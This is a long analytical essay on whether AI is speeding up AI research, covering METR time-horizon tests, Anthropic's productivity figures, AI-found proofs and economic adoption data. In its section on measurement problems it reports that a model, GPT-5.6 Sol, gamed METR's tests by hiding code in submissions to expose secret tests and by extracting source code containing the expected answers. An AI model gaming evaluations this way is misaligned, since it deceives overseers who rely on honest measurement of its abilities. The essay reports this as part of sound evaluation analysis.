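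The agents' research was poor. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One grader called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the researchers' own early ones, but tested them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out its six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work.

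Both agents had evidence that they were failing. AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, developers could use its judgements to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the agents' reviewer would have recognised a good one.

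Two papers are too few to show how often AI fails. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches, although scores this low are hard to explain by bias. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the willingness to abandon a bad idea.

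The agents may also not have represented the best AI. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software. The model used up its credits in just over two days and failed in much the same ways, though it found realistic data. The team couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. Both companies have since released better models. The results therefore apply to the summer of 2026 and are weak evidence of what Anthropic's unreleased models could do that autumn.

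Epoch AI got a similar result with a different test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how recent models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a paper they had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

Agents did better on an open problem in AI safety that Anthropic gave them in April 2026. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written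 the scoring system. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The scoring system may explain most of the difference. An agent that can see its score after every attempt can keep trying until the score goes up. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score and had to judge for themselves which results mattered. In a 2026 report on the economics of self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between broad and narrow abilities, and call for more data on where AI falls short of human researchers.

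There are signs that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise is more interesting than either figure, because the test can't show that AI has better judgement than people: another Claude model was the judge, and Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly.

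It is also unclear how much judgement AI needs in order to speed up research. Anthropic and Clark both argue that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks. If so, research could get much faster even if people kept choosing the direction and AI did nearly everything else. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress.

### Working faster and feeling faster

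Anthropic's figures for individual work are far higher than anyone's estimate of overall progress.

| What someone measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers' speed, in METR's first trial | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| Programmers' speed, in METR's later trial | Published 2026 | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Anthropic researchers' own estimate of their output | March 2026 | 4x |
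| Anthropic staff's own estimate, in informal polls | October 2026 | 12x |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8x |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | July to September 2026 | Over 45x |
| Anthropic's overall progress | October 2026 | About 2x |

The 45x figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing, which Infobae reported on in October. Infobae also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

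METR's first trial is the main reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR randomly chose which tasks sixteen experienced open-source developers could use AI for, and found that they took 19% longer with it, a result 4o4-ai also reports. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. If people can be wrong about whether AI helps at all, a poll of their estimates can't establish that it helps twelvefold.

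But the trial tested early-2025 tools on projects the developers already knew well. METR's later trial found a modest speed-up, which is probably an underestimate because the keenest AI users were reluctant to take part. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from AI are the hardest to recruit. Trials of this kind may therefore become unreliable as their results become more important.

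What employees mean by "4x" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict meaning, that AI tools are worth as much to the company as having each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour without them, including thinking and meetings. According to the post, it is very unlikely that AI was already helping that much. Somebody who finished four times as many small tasks could honestly answer "4x" and mean much less. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

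Code is easier to count than research, but an increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in research. Anthropic says its 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that it still implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. That is a big assumption, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as single-use tools. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with him.

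Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments don't increase, labour must rise by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
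3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain in labour keeps rising. She guesses that by now it is about 10 times.

Her answer is close to the 12x that staff reported, but the match depends on her guess that labour and experiments matter equally. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the second step gives about 6 times as much labour under her assumption. It gives less than 4 times as much if labour accounts for 70% of the result instead of half, and about 21 times as much if labour accounts for 30%. The staff's figure could therefore be right, but so could almost any other figure above 2x in the table.

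It also implies that if AI really doubled Anthropic's progress without extra chips, as METR concluded, AI must have made researchers several times more effective at everything they do, including deciding what to try. That is hard to reconcile with the agents that gave up on good ideas after a few hours, unless people supplied the judgement and AI removed nearly all of the other work. The doubling is easier to believe if more of it came from reinforcement learning or hiring than METR guessed.

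### What would settle it

The next year of scores from Anthropic's internal models should help a lot. Strong feedback would push the pace well beyond twice the old rate, even if the company bought chips no faster than before. A pace that stayed at double would suggest a one-off gain, although Cotra would reply that AI must help more and more to sustain it, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Estimates for the same data range from 1.1 to 2.9, so it will take several more models to distinguish strong feedback from a one-off gain.

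Google DeepMind adopted reasoning models and AI-written code without a clear acceleration, at least until October. If its index now starts rising faster as agents take over more of its research, with no sudden increase in computing power, the case that AI is causing the acceleration becomes much stronger. If its index keeps rising at the same rate while Anthropic's keeps accelerating, the cause is more likely to be something particular to Anthropic.

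Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models and more papers. They could improve the test by mixing the AI's papers with human ones and not telling the graders which is which. If agents without a scoring system to guide them started producing work that experts in the field accepted, the main gradualist objection to recursive self-improvement would no longer hold. If their papers were still well engineered but rejected after another year, that would suggest that companies still depend on people for the part of research that matters most.

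The companies could also run a better trial than any outsider can. Anthropic could randomly assign its newest model to some research projects and the previous model to others, give each project the same number of chips, and compare how much the resulting methods improve its AI. Staff would have less reason to refuse, because nobody would have to work without AI. The trial would also measure research rather than coding.

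METR's unredacted report may already contain part of the answer, since it includes the analysis of bottlenecks that Lambert's argument depends on. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants the subpoena to cover the full report.

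## What tests of AI ability say about real work

METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace relies mainly on test scores, as do many AI forecasts. An AI that passes a test can do the tasks on it, but the two sides disagree about how much of a person's job those tasks cover.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The two sides argue most about a test from METR, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It has 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took about an hour, and making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster took eight hours. Skilled people with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and METR timed the successful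 attempts.

Thirteen AI models then tried the same tasks. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ].

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

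The best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would start completing month-long software tasks (167 working hours) half the time between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and estimated the doubling time again:

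| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

People usually say the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about four. About half of the fall from 196 to 131 days comes from counting only models released since 2023, which had improved faster on the old tasks too. The rest comes from the new tasks. The revision lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although neither model had changed.

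The trend has held up well in outside tests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would still be right if the error were the same for every task, but not if METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

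### Where the tasks run out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described its enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

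Cheating also made ability harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

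METR enlarged the set again in November, adding much longer and more open-ended work, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The original graph was persuasive because someone had timed people doing the tasks, which is mostly no longer the case for the longest ones.

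### Extending the line

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes about two doublings, and going from a week to a working year takes between five and six. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long projects in mid-2027 and year-long ones in the summer of 2028. Even if the pace immediately returned to the earlier seven months per doubling, the dates would be early 2028 and early 2030.

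Gradualists don't usually dispute the measurements, but they doubt that the trend leads to an AI that can replace a worker. METR agrees with much of this, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't do everyone's job. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The task times also come from people who had never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours may therefore take an hour for the employee whom the AI would replace.

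An employee's year is partly a series of separate short tasks and partly work that depends on earlier events, such as remembering in October what a client said in March. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. AI ability is also uneven. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI fails at some simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly finishes other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. So no task length on the graph marks the point at which AI can do a worker's job. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project faced this problem when they had to guess the horizon of an Automated Coder.

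### Half the time isn't very often

A 50% success rate is useless for many important jobs, but it is a little better than it sounds because the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was unpredictable on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks it reliably completes can use it for those.

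If a job needs 80% success, horizons shrink to about a fifth. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A fivefold drop implies that *k* in the formula is about 0.86, which lets us estimate the rest of the curve. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
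| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

The bottom row is only illustrative, since METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure 99% properly. But it shows how a model can be very capable and still not reliable enough, which is the gap that worries Narayanan.

Rationalists reply that reliability is improving too. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and if they stay parallel, a fivefold gap between them means a delay of only about eight months at the current pace. It is now less clear that they are parallel. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, noticed that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to a slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model, while 50% horizons grew much faster. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour result caused excitement, was roughly on that slower trend at 80%. Noise in the longest tasks could explain some of this divergence.

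The largest reported gap is between AI performance on tests and on real work. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80% success horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates for the same models derived from METR's graph are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap may come from the requests rather than the AI's ability. METR made sure that a person could do each of its original tasks, but nobody checks the requests that staff type in during a working day. If 15% of those requests are impossible or too vague for anyone, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. On the curve above, the 94% horizon is a fifth as long as the 80% horizon, so such requests could account for a factor of five. That would still leave a factor of six or seven unexplained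 at OpenAI.

Timelines depend most on whether the gap is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, which is five doublings, ordinary work would follow the same line about 18 months later at the current pace. Kwa and colleagues found something like this in 2025 when they scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's graph implies. That is only four months of data from one company, but it is the best published evidence on whether the gap is growing, and it favours the gradualists.

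### Work that a computer can check

In the spring of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). He estimated that public models could already complete some software projects that would take a person between a month and several years. He put their success rate at about half, and only for projects where the result was easy to check and the work needed no new ideas. He thought horizons on such projects were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected them to be about four times as long.

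Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write tests for the program it is building, then keep changing the program until it passes. A bad decision does little harm, because a test fails and the AI tries again. Easy checking lets companies train AI on huge numbers of problems, and it also lets the AI check its own work while doing the job. Greenblatt thinks the second advantage matters more. In his view, the gap between work the AI can check itself and work only its trainers can check is much bigger than the gap between work only its trainers can check and work that is hard for anyone to check.

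He tried this on two software projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 years of labour. After an hour or two of instructions from him, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. Then he gave it a problem in AI research where people had already found most of the improvements. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar trouble.

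METR's November tests had similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

But AI's judgement is improving. A year earlier, every model's test designs had been "clearly below the bar", and by November Claude Opus 5.5's were "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend. Greenblatt thought that AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its other skills, yet he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had seen AI do things he hadn't expected so soon, and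 he thought companies might find ways to turn more of their research into work that AI can check.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the extreme case of checkable work, because a mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. On 20 November 2026, the day METR published its new results, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

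In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

This refutes the idea that language models can only rearrange solutions people have already found. Nor could the answers have leaked into the training data, a standard complaint about AI tests, because nobody had found them yet. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade, which counts against the view that AI was mainly good at hunting for them. Greenblatt's restriction to work without new ideas now looks too cautious, because AI can also find new ideas when it has a reliable way to check its work.

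What the proofs leave open is how much of this survives without the checker. Imagine an AI that has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a chance of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

that at least one works, and Lean will pick it out. Now imagine that the same AI writes 300 plans for a hospital merger, of which three are good. Someone has to read them all, and may not recognise the good ones until years after the merger. A success rate that is plenty for mathematics is worthless here.

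People also chose the famous problems, long before AI came along. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. A gradualist can fairly say that most professions have no equivalent of Lean, but can less reasonably keep saying that AI can't do anything truly difficult.

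### Will the line bend?

Nothing grows exponentially forever. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and its total number of cases traces an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Sceptics often say that AI progress will follow the same pattern. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander agrees that it eventually must, but argues that people are very bad at predicting when. Forecasters at the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official forecasts kept wrongly predicting the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would flatten, but the next model landed well above their curve.

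A technical reason for these failures is that the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a sigmoid.

For people who don't trust any model of AI progress, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a trend you know nothing else about will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, seven years before he was writing. The chance that it lasts at least *y* more years is then

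7 ÷ (7 + *y*),

which gives even odds of another seven years and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that calling a trend a "sigmoid" is enough to show it will soon level off. But it is a weak forecast, because the result depends on which trend you pick. The faster growth in time horizons began around 2024, and Lindy's Law gives a three-year-old trend a 40% chance of ending within two years. Alexander himself says that understanding what drives a trend is better than using Lindy's Law, and the serious arguments for a slowdown are attempts to do that.

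*METR Time Horizons* gives one version of the argument that growth will slow. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts problems and training reinforces whatever worked. Companies could expand this very quickly while it used only a small share of their chips, but they can't once it uses a large share. Buying more chips has a limit too, since continuing at the same rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 it hadn't, at least on METR's tasks. OpenAI's pretraining also sped up, starting in February according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

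That could matter for judgement too. Greenblatt suspects that outside the areas where companies do a lot of reinforcement learning, AI's judgement improves mainly through pretraining. If so, AI's performance on open-ended work may start to catch up. He offers this only as one possibility, and nobody has tested it.

The shape of the line also depends on what you plot. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat, so "exponential" and "flattening" describe the measure as much as the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people half an hour are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes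 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 came from this easier stretch, but AI has kept up the pace since then on the harder one, which suggests that it was improving faster than the graph shows.

None of this gives a good reason to expect the trend to stop in any particular year. A better reason to doubt the forecasts is that the trend may continue while measuring less and less of the work people need done.

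### A test that both sides could accept

METR has moved towards open-ended tasks, and Naam wants companies to publish how AI does on their real work. A convincing test would combine open-ended tasks with real work. An outside group would pick tasks at random from what people did at work last month, before anyone knew whether AI could do them. The workplaces would have to include hospitals and law firms as well as software companies. The AI would get the same files, messages and background as the employee. So would a second qualified person, whose failures would show which tasks couldn't be done with those materials.

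The people who needed the work would then judge both versions without knowing which was which, and say whether they would use each one. The testers would count the time people spent checking and repairing the work, and report results at 80% and 95% success as well as 50%. They would need fresh tasks each time, so that companies couldn't train on them, and someone to look for cheating.

Both sides should write down their predictions in advance. If Naam is right, the gap between AI performance on this test and on METR's checkable tasks will keep widening. If the rationalists are right that AI's progress on ordinary work lags its progress on checkable tasks by a fixed number of doublings, then by mid-2028 AI should be doing loosely specified office tasks that match the length of the checkable tasks it can do now, and doing them just as reliably.

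## How fast AI is spreading through the economy

A business that pays for AI finds out fairly soon whether it is useful, without anyone having to write a test. Economic data should therefore help both sides, but the headline figures are inconsistent. Around the start of 2026, American officials reported that 18% of firms used AI, while a survey of executives in four countries put the share at 69%. Both may be right, because "adoption" can mean having tried AI, using it often, reorganising work around it, or producing more because of it. Gradualists expect long delays before firms reach the last two.

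### Who uses AI, and how much

In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 57% of Americans reported that they or someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). The most common use was looking something up. About 21% reported using it as an assistant for work, and 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person.

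Surveys of workplaces give very different answers depending on the question:

| Who answered | What they reported | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| US firms | The same | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| US firms | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US firms | The same | September to October 2026 | 24.6% |
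| US firms with 250 or more staff | The same, averaged over six surveys | To October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US individuals | Use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Executives in four countries | Their firm actively uses AI | Published early 2026 | 69% |

The first five rows come from a survey that the Census Bureau sends to firms every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, attributes the jump in November 2025 to the bureau broadening its question. The growth since then is real. The latest national figure is 24.6%, from the consultancy Kent Applied's page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the rise is recent, as use was between 17% and 20% from December to early May (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). If use kept growing at its average pace since November 2025, half of American firms would be using AI by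 late 2029. At the pace since May, half would be using it by around the start of 2029.

Small firms lower the national figure because the bureau counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census study, found that weighting firms by their number of employees raised the share from 18% to 32%. People report more use than firms do. The 41% in the table comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and some of those people may be using a chatbot without their employer's knowledge. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure for firms, with more than half paying for AI by September 2026. But its data seem to cover customers of Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company, and those customers are probably keener on new technology than most firms.

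A few months of this data can be misleading. In September 2025 an investment firm's chart seemed to show big companies cooling on AI, as use among firms with at least 250 staff fell from about 14% to 12%. When the programmer Simon Willison reran the numbers a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), the figure for the same group was 40.7%, though on the broader question. He also found that since 19 October 2026 the bureau has been asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", because of a presidential order, so the next few results may be odd.

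Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI use. In 2023, they expected it to grow about twice as fast as it did, according to US Bureau of Economic Analysis research described by TechInformed. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

Even where AI use is common, it is often light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but the average was an hour and a half a week. Programmers are the big exception. Over 70% of them told the website Stack Overflow in 2026 that they used AI every day.

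Reorganisation is harder to count, and much of the evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, as one would expect from the history of electric motors. But they were customers talking to their supplier, and the interviews can't show how many other firms have reorganised in this way.

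Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years. National productivity growth also looks ordinary. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

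People have still taken up AI faster than they took up computers or the internet. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and just under half did by 1993. AI reached 41% three years after ChatGPT came out. The internet needed about seven years from the first popular web browser to reach half of American adults. AI had the advantage of arriving when people already owned the devices they would use it on.

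There is less evidence that AI's economic benefits are coming sooner than the PC's did. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% in the late 1990s, some fifteen years after the PC arrived. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so if AI follows the same schedule, ordinary productivity growth of 2.1% is unsurprising.

### Where the money is going

Revenue has grown far faster than the number of users. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

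Together, two of the fastest-growing companies in history had sales of $27 billion that quarter, about 0.3% of the roughly $8 trillion the American economy produced, and some of their customers were abroad. Anthropic's quarterly growth also slowed, from 144% the quarter before to 47%, though 47% a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year. If Anthropic kept that up, its revenue would reach about $80 billion a quarter by the autumn of 2027, or around 1% of American output. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly what it had been two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

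Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Building on this scale already affects national economic figures. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributes part of an upward revision to AI-related business investment. That is weak evidence that AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the chips inside.

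Fast-growing sales and ordinary productivity are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose 41% of workers use AI at work, each for the hour and a half a week that executives reported, and that in this time they do what would otherwise take three hours. In a 40-hour week, the saving is

0.41 × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 1.5%

of all working time. Spread over the three years to late 2025, this comes to half a percentage point a year, which is hard to pick out from the normal ups and downs. It also assumes that everyone spends the saved time producing something. The executives' own forecast is similarly modest. They expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

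### From more code to more software

If AI raises output anywhere soon, it should be in software. Programmers use AI more than almost anyone else, and GitHub, the website where many of them keep their code, records each stage of their work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same period would have made a poor comparison, because many who seem not to use AI use it privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete tasks on their own. The table shows their combined effect.

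| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to check) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

So commits rose 180% but releases rose 30%. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers had been publishing more new apps in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either the extra apps aren't much good or people need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which.

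This is close to what the weak-link argument predicts. The researchers estimated how easily extra AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if extra output can't make up for the shortage at all, and here it was 0.25, which is very low. To see what that implies, suppose that code and human effort matter equally at some stage, and measure each relative to its level before AI. The standard formula is then

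output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. With human effort unchanged, twice as much code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and so does an infinite amount. If the result then has to pass through a second stage of the same kind, the 26% shrinks to 10%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how an enormous increase at the beginning can almost vanish by the end.

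A rationalist can point out that the formula holds human effort fixed and that AI is moving into the later stages. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. The weak links still limit releases, but more work gets past them than a few years ago.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their number of accepted pull requests within twelve months and gave them unlimited AI tools. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

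The order had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. The 25% of developers who used it most roughly tripled their output over nine months, while light users gained nothing, though high productivity may partly explain the heavy use. The researchers estimate that AI accounts for between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling. They can't narrow the range because output rose for everyone in early 2026, including people who weren't using the tools. Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

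Somebody had to check all this code. The number of pull requests more than tripled as the workforce grew, but the number of reviewers rose only by half, so each had twice as much to do. The company coped by letting AI review AI's work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

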